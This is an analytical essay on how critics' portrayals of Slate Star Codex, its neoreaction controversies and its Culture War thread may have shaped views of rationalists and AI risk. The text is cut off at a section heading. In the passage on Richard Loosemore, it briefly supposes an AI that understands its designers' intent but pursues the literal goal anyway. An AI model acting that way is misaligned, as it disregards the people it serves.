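# Critics' portrayals of Slate Star Codex and their effect on how rationalism and AI risk are judged

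## The blog, the rationalists and the warning about AI

Slate Star Codex was a blog that the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote from 2013 to 2020 and has continued since 2021 as Astral Codex Ten. It covers medicine, statistics, politics and philosophy, and is the best-known publication of the rationalist community, whose members have gathered around a handful of blogs since the late 2000s to try to reason better. Many rationalists believe that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, a claim usually shortened to "AI risk". Almost from the start, critics have accused the blog of sheltering, excusing or spreading reactionary and racist ideas, and some now cite that history as a reason to distrust the warning about AI. It is harder to determine whether this argument has changed many minds.

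Alexander was born in 1984, studied philosophy, took a medical degree at University College Cork in 2012 and trained as a psychiatrist in Michigan, according to his biography on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with given resources. His early essays appeared under the user name Yvain on LessWrong, the rationalists' group blog. He opened Slate Star Codex on 12 February 2013 under his first and middle names only. In *Still Alive*, his relaunch post of January 2021, he recalled that an earlier blog under his real name had hurt him in job interviews. In June 2020 he deleted all 1,557 posts because a New York Times reporter planned to print his surname. The posts were back by late July, with comments closed. Alexander had quit his job by the time he opened Astral Codex Ten on the newsletter platform Substack on 21 January 2021, and he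 published his surname there himself.

### Who the rationalists are

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded LessWrong in February 2009. Its core text is the Sequences, a long series of essays he wrote between 2006 and 2009. They teach readers to assign each belief a degree of confidence, adjust it as evidence comes in, and watch for the errors in judgment that psychologists have catalogued. LessWrong members use "rationality" to mean both believing what is true and acting to get what one wants.

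In *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong* (2014), Alexander credited LessWrong's members with learning, among other things, why people fail to do what they have decided to do, how much difference a trivial inconvenience can make, and how many medical findings fail to hold up. He also wrote that 30% of the site's users considered themselves effective altruists and that as a group they gave more than a million dollars a year to charity. He was careful not to give LessWrong too much credit for this, since the founders of the main effective altruist organisations had come to it from charity work. His list does not mention the danger from AI.

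Concern about AI predates LessWrong. According to LessWrong's own page of criticisms, its founders recruited some of the first users from SL4, a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Yudkowsky also helped to found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. The community's interests in reasoning and AI suit each other. Nobody can point to a past AI catastrophe, so worrying about one requires people to reason about machines that do not yet exist and to act on a probability well short of certainty. A community that practises this kind of reasoning will probably have more members who worry about AI than most communities do. Many members think theirs is one of the few groups with any chance of preventing the disaster.

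Still, many rationalists came for something other than AI. In 2016 the community surveyed itself and asked what people wanted from a successor to LessWrong. Of the roughly 1,460 people who answered the question about AI, 13% wanted more on the subject and 31% wanted less.

### How a blog about other things became the public face

By 2016 LessWrong was struggling. About 85% of the survey's respondents had not commented there in the past year. About 64% said they regularly read Slate Star Codex, compared with 13% for LessWrong. The gap is very large, though probably exaggerated because the organisers had opened the survey that year to readers of the offshoot blogs. After Yudkowsky stepped back from the site, a contributor to a community wiki text on LessWrong described Alexander as arguably "the most influential remaining figurehead".

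In *What is Astral Codex Ten?*, Alexander lists the blog's usual subjects as reasoning, science, psychiatry, medicine, ethics, genetics, AI, economics and politics. AI risk is a theme of only one of the eleven old posts he recommends to newcomers, "Meditations on Moloch", an essay on how people who each act sensibly can end up with a result that none of them wants. Someone could follow the blog for its reviews of drug trials and only occasionally come across the AI argument. AI seems to have mattered more to readers in the technology industry. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander attributes the blog's popularity with them to its discussion of scientific and technological progress, "especially artificial intelligence". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was among those who praised the blog.

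Alexander's deletion of the blog brought it to the notice of people who had never read it. By his count, 513,000 people read the post explaining why he had deleted it. He has since become more closely associated with AI, most visibly by co-writing the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. A reporter looking into who is worried about AI will therefore come across Slate Star Codex early, along with what critics have written about it.

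### Holding, hosting and leading

Critics repeatedly use two terms. Neoreaction is an online anti-democratic movement built on the writings of Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as "Mencius Moldbug". Human biodiversity, or HBD, is its proponents' name for the claim that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence; critics call it race science. The two often appear together, and Yarvin himself reportedly believes in natural racial hierarchies. But a person can hold either view without the other, so evidence that someone holds one does not show that they hold both.

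Critics who call the blog reactionary may mean that Alexander holds reactionary views, that he hosts people who hold them, or that his blog leads readers towards them. Any of these claims could be true while the other two are false, and each requires different evidence.

To show that Alexander *holds* reactionary views, a critic needs his own statements in context, preferably more than one. Private statements deserve extra weight where he had a motive to be discreet in public. His long 2013 rebuttal of neoreaction, "The Anti-Reactionary FAQ", is good evidence that he was not a neoreactionary when he wrote it, but much weaker evidence about his views on HBD, for the reason just given. Alexander wrote in a 2021 reply that he was a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden and, as far as he could remember, for Elizabeth Warren in the primary. His votes count against the idea that he supported Donald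 Trump, but they don't show what he thinks about genetics. Acquaintance is worse evidence than either the FAQ or his votes. When responding in the same reply to the suggestion that he was linked to the investor Peter Thiel, Alexander said they had once exchanged about two sentences at a party.

*Hosting* is the easiest charge to check, since it concerns who could post, what they posted and what Alexander removed. He does not really dispute that he let neoreactionaries keep commenting. In 2022 Wikipedia's *Slate Star Codex* article, drawing on a New Yorker profile, said he did so because he thought debate was better than outright bans. (The article no longer includes this sentence.) The disagreement is over whether this was a good policy. To judge that, one would want to know how much of the discussion these commenters took up, whether others answered them, and whether Alexander applied his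 rules to them as strictly as to everyone else.

RationalWiki, a wiki run by sceptics that has long been hostile to LessWrong, opens the "political and social views" section of its article *Scott Alexander* with the complaint that he does not always censor racist and sexist material. This is a fact about his moderation, but under that heading a reader will take it as evidence of his beliefs.

*Leading* is the charge with the most serious consequences and the hardest to prove. It means that some readers hold reactionary views they would not hold if the blog had never existed. Testimony from converts would help, as would a survey asking neoreactionaries where they first met the ideas. Effective altruists ran a survey of that kind about their own movement in 2017, and Slate Star Codex ranked fourth among the ways respondents had first heard of it, so the blog evidently can introduce people to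 a movement. But people can hear of a movement without being converted to it, and a forum that tolerates reactionaries will attract people who already were reactionaries. Even a high count of reactionary readers would not show how many the blog had persuaded. Measuring that would require the same readers' opinions at two dates, ideally alongside those of similar people who never read the blog.

Alexander's intentions do not settle this charge. He wrote a rebuttal of neoreaction, but he also wrote a devil's advocate account that made the case for it as well as he could, and some readers may have found that case more convincing than the rebuttal.

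### Who says it, and why they say it

If one of the charges is true, it is not obvious what follows for AI risk. A reader can judge a claim by the reasons and evidence offered for it, or by the person or group who makes it.

*AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, October 2026) is an unusually pure example of judging a view by its source. It begins with the verdict "These people shouldn't make policy" and supports it by describing who they are. Gyges charges that AI safety has at its centre a cult founded by a writer of fan fiction (Yudkowsky, who wrote a long and popular Harry Potter story), and that everyone else in the field serves as the cult's smokescreen. This opening gives readers grounds to distrust some people, but that isn't evidence that advanced AI would be safe.

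Shortly before, the psychologist Steven Pinker had raised the other kind of objection with Alexander. Pinker argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to superhuman machines, and that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to place the ceiling just below human level. Readers can judge these arguments without knowing anything about either man. Alexander also accused Pinker of personal attacks, which Pinker denied, but said he would address the arguments first and impugn Pinker's honour afterwards.

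Pinker publicly backed Alexander against the Times in 2020, so a low opinion of the blog is unlikely to explain his doubts about AI.

Few people can assess for themselves a forecast about machines that nobody has built, so most have to rely on someone else's judgment. It is then reasonable, rather than fallacious, to consider that person's track record, interests and habits of thought. If rationalists had accepted claims about race on poor evidence, that would be some reason to trust their other unusual conclusions less. How much less depends on whether the same habits led to both sets of conclusions, and on how many people with no connection to the blogs have reached the same view of AI.

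By the rationalists' own arithmetic, discrediting a source cancels the effect of its testimony but does not count as evidence against its claim, unless there is reason to think the source tends to be wrong more often than chance. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. A rationalist then warns of one, and the reader thinks such a warning is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds become 3 to 19, or about 14%. If the reader later decides that this person would have given the warning in either case, the factor of three falls to one and the estimate goes back to 5%.

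### What would show an effect

The most direct evidence that the blog's reputation has changed opinion about AI risk would be a writer who cites that reputation as a reason for doubt. Duncan (2026), a software engineer, comes close in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, describing a community that incubated "race science, and an affection for autocracy" and arguing that this matters now that its alumni are asking for public trust on AI. But the same sentence also lists salvation stories and abusive experiments, and it concerns the whole community rather than one blog, so it is hard to say how much of the distrust comes from Slate Star Codex. Gyges is a weaker example because the opening complaint is about Yudkowsky, and a reader could accept it without having heard of Alexander. Even a writer who did cite the blog's reputation might have been persuaded by something else, since people who already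 disbelieve a claim tend to collect reasons for disbelieving it.

A change in coverage after a prominent portrayal would be another kind of evidence. The obvious portrayal to test is the Times profile of the blog, published in February 2021. One could compare how the same reporters or newspapers treated AI risk before and after the profile, and look for its phrases and examples in later articles. But the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 greatly changed how journalists wrote about AI. The comparison would pick up that change too, so it would need a control, such as outlets that never repeated the charges against the blog.

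A survey experiment could in principle provide better evidence. Researchers would give everyone the same argument about AI risk, tell a random half beforehand what critics say about the blog, and see whether that half found the argument less convincing. Finding only that people who dislike the blog are also sceptical about AI would not be enough, because the two groups could overlap for reasons of politics or profession. The experiment would show whether the criticism can change opinion, and by how much, but estimating its actual effect would also require knowing how many people had come across it.

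An article that mentions both the reactionaries in the blog's comments and the fear of AI is not evidence that the reactionaries affected how the reporter judged that fear. Any thorough profile of the rationalists will mention both, because both are part of the story. The reporter may think the fear is well founded. And if the article is dismissive about AI, the reporter may have found the idea absurd first and then looked for something discreditable about the people who hold it.

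Scorn for the rationalists' fears about AI also has other sources. On its page of criticisms, LessWrong lists the association with neoreaction separately from the mockery of its ideas about AI. It attributes RationalWiki's contempt to the fringe character of transhumanism, grouping AI takeover with cronics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. A sceptic could therefore laugh at the idea of an AI takeover because it sounded like cryonics, without being influenced by Slate Star Codex.

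## The first critics and the neoreactionaries, 2013 to 2018

On 3 March 2013, less than three weeks after opening Slate Star Codex, Alexander posted "Reactionary Philosophy in an Enormous, Planet-Sized Nutshell", a long essay that made the case for neoreaction. He said at the start that he did not believe it. He had been reading Yarvin's blog and questioning a few reactionaries in a chat room, and he wanted to argue against them, but nobody had written a summary he could argue against, so he wrote one himself. He told readers to expect his counterargument in a week, or perhaps a month, but he did not publish it until October.

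### The case for reaction

The essay starts with a reason to distrust conventional opinion. People in imperial China, medieval Spain and the Soviet Union all thought their way of life was obviously the best, so people in modern democracies should be suspicious when they think the same of theirs. Democracies tolerate critics, but mostly reward those who want the country to go faster in the direction it is already going. Alexander compares these critics to a Russian under Stalin who complains that the country needs fifty Stalins. Anyone who wants to undo a century of change is likely to lose their job for it. Readers should therefore be wary of what universities and newspapers tell them on questions where only one answer is safe, and his main example is race.

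He then compares the present with the past, and credits technology with making people far richer and healthier than they were in 1700. He finds that crime and schooling have become worse despite better technology. British records seem to show that crime has risen about a hundredfold since Victorian times, and he could not have answered much of Harvard's 1899 entrance exam.

In the long middle part, on race, Alexander considers three explanations of why some groups do better than others: outside circumstances such as oppression, culture, and biology. He rejects oppression as the explanation of present-day gaps, partly because the income gap between black and white Americans had barely moved since 1974 while discrimination fell. He then assumes "by fiat" that biology is not the answer either, and builds the rest on culture. This leads him to several policies: minorities should assimilate, immigration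 should favour groups likely to fit in, rich countries should be free to invest in poor ones without being called colonialists, and convicts should be allowed to choose a whipping over prison. He keeps repeating that people in a hole should stop digging, and presents all of these policies as ways to stop making things worse.

The argument for monarchy comes near the end. A scientist can see how to fix science and a politician can see how to end corporate welfare, but whoever makes the change alone loses out to rivals who don't. Only someone who stands outside the system and controls all of it could make the change. Russia had such a person in the Czar, and Alexander nominates a clone of James II for the role.

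Neoreactionaries were delighted with the essay. *Neoreactionary Canon* (2014), a reading list for newcomers by the neoreactionaries Laliberte and Anissimov, includes it among four "major works", with an open letter by Yarvin and *The Dark Enlightenment* by the British philosopher Nick Land. According to the blog Isegoria, the essay passed the ideological Turing test, which means a reader could not tell its author from a believer.

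Critics fault the essay for this. Writing a fair account of a view one rejects is respectable, and Alexander said he was attempting that. But his promised reply did not appear for seven months, and until then the essay gave newcomers the case a believer would have made, with more humor. One reader who had never heard of the movement called its attack on progressivism persuasive but did not see how it led to the divine right of kings. This is some evidence that the essay moved people on particular points, but not that it converted them.

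Defenders reply that Alexander warned his readers not to mistake the views for his own. The warning covers most of the essay, but in the race passage he partly speaks for himself. He writes that the biological explanation "sort of creeps me out" and that he disagrees with it. He also writes that people who dismiss it as discredited do it a disservice, recommends an unpublished article as an "extraordinarily impressive" defence, and asks readers for the best rebuttals they can find. Since he both praised the article and asked for rebuttals, he seems to have been undecided, and more open to the idea than his warning suggests.

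He ended by telling commenters that they could argue for the racist parts of the philosophy in the manner of "dry scientific racism", but that he would delete slurs and probably ban whoever posted them. The charge that he hosted such views is therefore true for March 2013.

### The case against

Slate Star Codex published *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, 30,000 words long by Alexander's count, on 20 October 2013. He began by worrying that he had argued the reactionary side too well in March, sometimes with points that reactionaries themselves did not think important. This time he criticized the writings of two reactionaries, Yarvin, who wanted a state run like a corporation, and Michael Anissimov, who blogged at More Right and leaned towards feudal monarchy.

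Anissimov had claimed that modern society was in severe decline, citing symptoms such as crime, suicide, debt and unhappiness. Alexander reasoned that if progressive politics was to blame, and had been advancing since the French Revolution, the decline should last for generations and show up in most Western countries. He found little that met this standard. The American suicide rate fell by about 20% between 1960 and 2002, and the British rate peaked in 1905. Happiness had risen in 19 of the 26 countries with long records. The worst of the debt figures came from a graph that ignored inflation and economic growth, an error Anissimov corrected when Alexander pointed it out.

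On crime, Alexander argued against his own March essay, in which he had quoted a Victorian writer's claim that a man could walk anywhere in England, at any hour, without a thought of danger. In the FAQ he quoted the same passage, a favourite of Yarvin's, and disputed it. Recorded crime goes up when there are more police or when Parliament changes a definition, so criminologists prefer to compare murders, which are hard to overlook. The Victorian murder rate was usually between one and two per 100,000 people a year, and the modern British rate was 1.2. The Victorians did not feel safe, either. In the late 1850s and early 1860s, Londoners were so afraid of being strangled by robbers that someone advertised a spiked steel collar.

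Anyone who read both pieces would have stopped believing that crime had risen a hundredfold. But Alexander promised to rebut only some of the March essay. In the comments under the FAQ, he wrote that he was much more likely to agree with reactionaries about concrete policies than about their theories, and that many of the passages about not digging seemed to him mostly correct. Those passages covered assimilation, immigration, foreign investment and corporal punishment. Defenders who offer the FAQ as proof that he rejected everything in the summary therefore overstate their case. He rejected monarchy and the story of general decline but kept some of the policies, most of which an ordinary conservative could also have supported.

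In March 2014 he put a note at the top of the FAQ saying that he no longer endorsed all of it. He wrote that the section on decline was weaker than it should be, and that reactionaries had reasonably complained that he treated them all as followers of Anissimov. He still thought many of the conclusions were correct. Neoreactionaries also complained that he had not done justice to two of Yarvin's main ideas. One was the "Cathedral", Yarvin's name for the universities and the press as an unofficial state church. The other was "demotism", a category that groups democracy with communism and fascism because all of them claim to rule for the people.

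### Feminism and Trump

Some of the hostility to the blog was unrelated to neoreaction. In December 2014 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, wrote in a comment on his own blog that as a shy young man he had been terrified of making an unwanted advance. Laurie Penny answered in the New Statesman that male nerds had suffered, but that this was different from structural oppression. Amanda Marcotte was much harsher. Alexander replied to both on 1 January 2015 in a post, "Untitled". He argued that writers who called lonely, awkward men "entitled" were shaming people who were already miserable, and that the shortage of women in computing begins too early in life for sexism at work to explain it.

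The usual objection is that Alexander wrote about the cruellest feminists on the internet as if they represented all of feminism. In a later post, "SSC on Feminism", he said he had meant one frightening corner of the movement, which was "absolutely not the entirety" of it, and that he was trying to generalise less. This concedes much of the objection, though he left the older posts unchanged. In 2015 the Iranian secularist Kaveh Mousavi, who shared some of his complaints about online activists, raised a different objection, which generalising less about feminists doesn't answer. Mousavi thought Alexander treated social justice advocates and social conservatives as equivalent, and so made light of discrimination against women and minorities.

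"You Are Still Crying Wolf" appeared in November 2016, a week after Donald Trump won the presidency. Alexander had urged readers to vote for any of Trump's three main opponents, and he still thought Trump unfit for office. But he denied that Trump had run as an open racist. According to exit polls, Trump had done better than the previous Republican candidate among black, Hispanic and Asian voters, and hardly better among white ones. Alexander warned that people who called Trump a white supremacist would be ignored when a real one appeared.

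Critics replied that a politician can appeal to racial resentment without announcing it, and pointed to Trump's proposal to bar Muslims from entering the country. Alexander had anticipated the first point, arguing that if every denial of racism counts as a coded signal to racists, no evidence could ever clear anyone. That is a fair objection to arguments from hidden meanings, but Trump proposed the ban openly. The exit polls don't settle the question, because they record who voted for Trump, not what he offered voters. Still, the post makes a claim about one candidate, whom Alexander opposed, and critics who treat it as reactionary are using the word too loosely.

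### Two reporters

The first national coverage came in November 2013, a month after the FAQ, when TechCrunch, a news site about start-ups, published Klint Finley's "Geeks for Monarchy". Finley alleged that a circle of anti-democratic bloggers had found an audience among technology people, including on LessWrong, and that some of their ideas resembled those of prominent investors. The quotations from Anissimov and Yarvin support what Finley wrote about the bloggers, who stated their opinions openly. The evidence about the investors is weaker. Peter Thiel had written in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, but that doesn't show that he favored monarchy.

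Yudkowsky replied in the comments that LessWrong did not acknowledge More Right as an offshoot, that he and his colleagues were on the side of the Enlightenment, and that he had found Alexander's rebuttal convincing enough to look no further. So within weeks the FAQ had become the rationalists' standard reply to the charge. Finley's article was about politics and did not assess the danger from AI. A hostile reader could have connected the politics to AI, since Anissimov had once handled publicity for Yudkowsky's institute.

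Sam Frank met the rationalists for his report "Come With Us If You Want to Live", published in the January 2015 issue of Harper's. The subtitle placed him "among the apocalyptic libertarians of Silicon Valley". Frank had taken part in Occupy Wall Street and was looking for new ways to organise a society, a search that led him from Yudkowsky in Berkeley to Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the Ethereum blockchain. The political allegation was that Thiel and his peers "believe too much in the power of an elite", which is quite different from neoreaction. Thiel's own statements could support the allegation, but they don't show that it applies to everyone at a rationalist workshop.

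*Call Them Rationalists*, an essay by a novelist in residence at the rationalists' event centre in Berkeley, reports that people there widely deride the Harper's piece. The novelist partly agrees with them. Frank builds trust with stories about socialist summer camp, then uses it to make the rationalists look peculiar. Frank writes that LessWrong seems "written as if for aliens" and that Yudkowsky's body looks "slightly alien to him". These descriptions show how strange Frank found the people and could easily make a reader less inclined to listen to a warning about AI. But the mockery is quite apolitical. Frank portrays Yudkowsky as an oddball who talks probability for eight minutes to a stranger in a mathematics T-shirt, not as a man of the far right.

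### RationalWiki, SneerClub and the basilisk

RationalWiki's volunteers have been the most persistent of the early critics. Their page *Scott Alexander* is more mixed than its reputation suggests. They call the FAQ the definitive takedown of neoreaction and credit Alexander with defending trigger warnings and documenting the harms of discrimination. They also charge that his list of recommended blogs is full of neoreactionaries, that he knows many of them personally, and that he keeps discussing their ideas. He did keep discussing those ideas, but that doesn't establish that he agreed with them. On that question, the editors rely mostly on his other posts and on an email that became public in 2021.

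Some of their quotations are better evidence than others. The page quotes Alexander on "the sane 30%-or-so of feminists", which sounds as if he thought the other 70% were insane. An endnote explains that by "sane" he meant willing to have a rational discussion with someone they were tempted to consider an evil enemy. That is still rude, but it is a different claim, and most readers don't reach the endnotes. The page also quotes him accusing some essays of "blurring the already thin line between feminism and literally Voldemort". The line is a joke about those essays, though plainly a hostile one.

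Another quotation is more damaging. In August 2017 a Google engineer, James Damore, circulated a memo arguing that differences in interests partly explain why so few women work in technology, an argument close to one Alexander had posted that month. Alexander wrote on Reddit that he had "huge respect" for what Damore was attempting but called it doomed. He thought it better to maintain "an underground of people who know what's up" and restrain the worst excesses quietly. He supported the memo's content but advised against its tactics, though RationalWiki's editors say that he enthusiastically supported the memo. The comment is good evidence that he believed people with his views on diversity should sometimes be discreet about them, which makes his public disclaimers on related subjects somewhat less reassuring.

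On AI, the editors use both ways of judging a claim. They point out that Alexander is not a computer scientist, and neither are most of the staff at Yudkowsky's institute. They also cite an argument by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. People worried about AI often imagine a machine that tries to serve human goals, gets them badly wrong and destroys everyone. Loosemore objects that a machine capable of such a blunder would not deserve to be called intelligent. The standard reply is that a machine might understand what its designers meant without caring about it, and go on pursuing the goal they actually gave it.

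The page itself contains an answer to the complaint about credentials. Its editors list among Alexander's notable works a May 2015 post, "AI Researchers on AI Risk", which they describe as a long collection of quotations from "actual computer scientists" on why the danger deserves to be taken seriously. A reader who distrusted Alexander could follow that link and judge the warnings of people who had nothing to do with his blog.

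RationalWiki is much better known for its page on Roko's basilisk. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI, built to do good, might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped create it. On this reasoning, just hearing of the idea puts a person at risk. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the site for years, which made it famous. RationalWiki's page presents the affair as clever people frightening themselves with a machine they had made up.

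All this began before the political charge. In March 2009, a month after LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky was already replying to people who called him a cult leader, and Roko's post appeared more than two years before Slate Star Codex began. Politics therefore cannot be what first made AI risk seem ridiculous to the early sceptics. At most it gave them another reason to avoid the people who believed in it. LessWrong Wiki's *Criticisms of the rationalist movement* describes neoreaction, which Yudkowsky and Alexander had both explicitly rejected, as an idea "notoriously adjacent" to the community. It cites *The Silicon Ideology*, a left-wing essay that classes neoreaction as a kind of fascism, among the criticisms that connect the two anyway.

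SneerClub, a Reddit forum where members post passages from rationalist writers to mock them, had no single author or thesis. Its members accused Alexander of racism, sympathy with neoreaction and long-windedness, and they ridiculed fear of AI as another symptom of the same problems. They usually quoted accurately, because the joke depends on the original words, but a forum that collects only the worst passages cannot show how typical they are. Members also did not pretend to be neutral. One participant in a successor forum wrote that the least charitable explanation of anything Alexander did was generally the most plausible. Almost any quotation will seem to confirm that rule to someone who already believes it. The forum may still turn up real evidence, but each item needs checking against the post it came from.

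### Neoreaction a Basilisk

Elizabeth Sandifer, a critic who until then had written mainly about *Doctor Who* and comics, addressed neoreaction and AI together in *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a book about Yarvin, Land and Yudkowsky that she funded on Kickstarter in 2016. Rationalists complained that it smeared them, and Sandifer replied that May in *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, published by Eruditorum Press.

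Sandifer begins by conceding that Yudkowsky is not a neoreactionary, has explicitly repudiated the philosophy and has shown only hostility to its worst beliefs. Sandifer even calls him one of the book's good guys, but also a "crackpot" who has accomplished nothing of significance in artificial intelligence and leads something like a cult. Sandifer withdraws the political charge entirely but keeps the contempt for Yudkowsky's work on AI, which makes this an unusually clear case of ridicule that does not depend on politics.

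Sandifer claims that the wider community intersects with neoreaction "somewhat heavily" and lists several connections. Anissimov named his blog after LessWrong. Yarvin used to comment on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky got his start, and Yarvin and Yudkowsky both received money from Thiel. Land put a character called Alex Scott into a horror novella. Most of these connections are acquaintance or allusion, and one counts against the claim, since Yarvin also wrote about Yudkowsky in order to reject him. Sandifer's better evidence comes from former LessWrong members, who remembered a vocal neoreactionary minority and a larger group happy to hear it out. Defenders usually cite the community's 2016 survey, in which 28 of 3,060 respondents, just under 1%, called themselves neoreactionaries. Critics respond by pointing to the larger group of willing listeners that Sandifer describes, though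 nobody has a figure for its size.

Sandifer also makes the sharpest version of the complaint about the two 2013 posts, which is that the March essay is one of the better sympathetic summaries of neoreaction, while the FAQ is "ridiculously bogged down in tiny details of arguments" and lacks any criticism of the big picture. This is about right as a description of how the two read, because the essay tells a story and the FAQ checks statistics, and people remember stories. It is less fair about the contents. Later parts of the FAQ take on large subjects, including monarchy, the meaning of progressivism and Yarvin's corporate state. Testing a claim that crime has risen a hundredfold also requires going into the details.

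Some of these critics were connected. David Gerard, the main author of RationalWiki's page on the basilisk, discussed the book with Sandifer on a podcast and was a regular at SneerClub. An allegation that appears on RationalWiki, in the book and at SneerClub may therefore come from only one or two people.

In the comments under Sandifer's post, a newcomer who had met the AI argument through a joke about it was told to disregard its source. This reader, who hoped to write science fiction about robots, had followthe link to RationalWiki's basilisk page and found it hilarious. The page had also led them to a good deal of material on AI that was new to them. Another commenter replied that LessWrong had almost nothing to do with real AI work, and that actual researchers "punch walls when MIRI comes up", referring to Yudkowsky's institute. This is only one person's experience, and neoreaction played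 no part in the advice, although it was in the title of the book under discussion.

Other critics went on to use the politics as a reason to distrust Alexander in general. *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024), a blog post that takes its core critique from Sandifer, opens with the claim that Alexander "cannot be trusted as a source or a commentator". A reader who accepted that would presumably also discount what he writes about AI.

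### Alexander on Yarvin, ten years later

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, written a decade after the FAQ, Alexander tentatively concludes that his rebuttal wasn't worth it. He recalls that the movement's supporters assumed he must like it because he discussed it, and filled his comments for years. Its enemies assumed the same and harassed him. He now thinks neoreaction was never more than "a few hundred very online people LARPing about monarchy" (play-acting). He argues that Trump's populism left a movement devoted to elites with nowhere to go, and that Putin's invasion of Ukraine undermined its best argument, that dictators are competent.

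He also says people were drawn in because neoreaction mixed a few interesting ideas with many terrible ones, and some readers who first met the interesting ones there thought they had to accept the rest. If he is right, this also bears on his own essay of March 2013, where some readers first encountered neoreactionary ideas, though he doesn't make the connection.

By 2025 Yarvin was urging Trump to take more power, and the journalist Cathy Young had attacked him in an article, "The Blogger Who Hates America". Yarvin's admirers replied that his old blog answered her objections. In May, Alexander wrote in *Moldbug Sold Out*, on Astral Codex Ten, that both sides were right, because Yarvin had abandoned those answers. The younger Yarvin had thought that a populist strongman would end in something like Hitler, and had designed safeguards. The ruler must not come to power through ordinary politics.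 A board of directors must be able to dismiss him, with cryptographic locks on the army's weapons to enforce the decision. The world must also consist of many small states that people could easily leave. Alexander drew sixteen tests for a genuine reactionary regime from the old posts, and scored the Trump administration at "zero out of sixteen".

Alexander also attacked Yarvin's newer argument that companies such as Apple are run like monarchies and do better work than governments. He replied that a company can safely have an all-powerful boss because the state enforces the company's rules. Nobody above the state can enforce the state's own rules, which is why constitutions divide power. He invited Yarvin to explain where he had changed his mind and why the old warnings no longer applied.

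This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Alexander is a neoreactionary in disguise. In the same post, though, he says that in 2013 he enjoyed Yarvin's blog and thought parts of it were good, although he disagreed with it. He says he had hoped the neoreactionaries would keep the good parts and drop the rest. He had said much the same under the FAQ twelve years earlier.

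## The Culture War thread and The Motte

Many of the offensive quotations that critics collect about Slate Star Codex come from r/slatestarcodex, a Reddit forum that a reader set up for discussing the blog. Alexander gives his account of what happened there in the blog post *RIP Culture War Thread* (22 February 2019).

Arguments about Trump, race and gender began to take over the forum, so its moderators confined them to a single weekly thread that other members could ignore. The rest of the forum went back to cognitive science and medicine, as the moderators had hoped. But the thread grew to thousands of comments a week, some from people who had come from elsewhere on Reddit and had never heard of the blog. It became a separate community with different members and norms.

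Moderators elsewhere on Reddit have had a similar experience. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) describes a forum whose moderators banned American politics everywhere except in one weekly thread, which members then used heavily, often to post opinions that were not unpopular. A separate thread spares people who dislike political argument and is easy to find for people who enjoy it, so over time it will probably fill with people who enjoy it, whatever their politics.

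Six volunteers moderated r/slatestarcodex, and Alexander credits them with thoroughly removing spam, slurs, trolling and abuse. The moderators of The Motte, the forum that succeeded the thread, ask members not to shame people, enforce conformity, vilify whole groups or recruit for a cause. Members can argue for almost anything if they follow these rules on how to argue. Someone could propose an all-white state as long as they were polite about it, and a former participant recalled that moderators might ban a member who called that person out.

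Alexander admits that he rarely read the thread, so his praise of it rests largely on testimonials. Participants told him it was the most civil place they knew for arguing about politics, though one also complained of "overtly racist and stupid posts". He lists some of its better subjects, including Washington State's carbon taxes, the socialist case for and against open borders, and a comparison of the Rule of St Benedict with modern codes of conduct. The testimonials show that the thread had good discussions but not how common they were, because people who were sorry to see it close are not a fair sample of its users.

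### Who took part

Alexander's most recent survey of the blog's readers had found that 51% of the thread's participants placed themselves left of centre and 49% right of centre. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by slightly less than two to one. Only about 14% of participants viewed Trump even somewhat favourably, compared with 40% of Americans.

Few participants were ordinary conservatives. Those on the right were more likely to be libertarians or neoreactionaries, though the survey form described neoreaction as wanting a country more like Singapore, which may have led people with no interest in Yarvin to choose it. About 7% identified with the alt-right, a loose far-right movement with white nationalists at its core, and one person identified as a neo-Nazi. Thirteen percent were against homosexuality.

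These figures contradict the claim that the thread consisted entirely of the far right. They are much weaker evidence of what a visitor would have read, because the survey counted each participant once, however much that person wrote. If, for example, the 51% on the left each wrote two comments a week and the 49% on the right each wrote six, the right would have written about 74% of the comments. Readers also voted comments up or down, which affected what others saw first.

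Alexander looked at comments as well as people. When someone challenged him to show that the thread was not right-wing, he picked ten comments at random and judged four neutral, three left-wing and three conservative. A sample that small is compatible with a true conservative share of about 7% to 65%. To answer a charge of bias against transgender people, he checked three weeks of threads and found five mentions of the subject, none hostile. Five seems very low for threads of that size, and he doesn't explain how he searched.

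He suspected that his critics were mostly liberals from the San Francisco Bay Area who had never been anywhere with many right-wingers. That may explain some of the complaints, but it doesn't explain those from people who had taken part for years before giving up.

Several of them appeared in the comments under a post by Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist whose remarks about shyness had led to "Untitled". One, signing as "sad anon", had argued with white nationalists in the thread for more than two years and said that the survey supported the opposite conclusion when restricted to frequent commenters. As sad anon acknowledged, the analysis behind this claim covered the blog's own comment section, which was a different forum. Sad anon also linked to a defence of white nationalism that had received glowing praise and almost no counterargument, and to a comment that advocated starting violence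 against the left. Sad anon called these examples cherry-picked, but they show what members would sometimes applaud.

Nobody seems to have counted the thread's comments by political view in a sample large enough to establish its political balance. Judging by the evidence, its participants were probably politically mixed, with those on the right writing more and receiving more approval on race in particular.

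### Why Alexander asked for it to go

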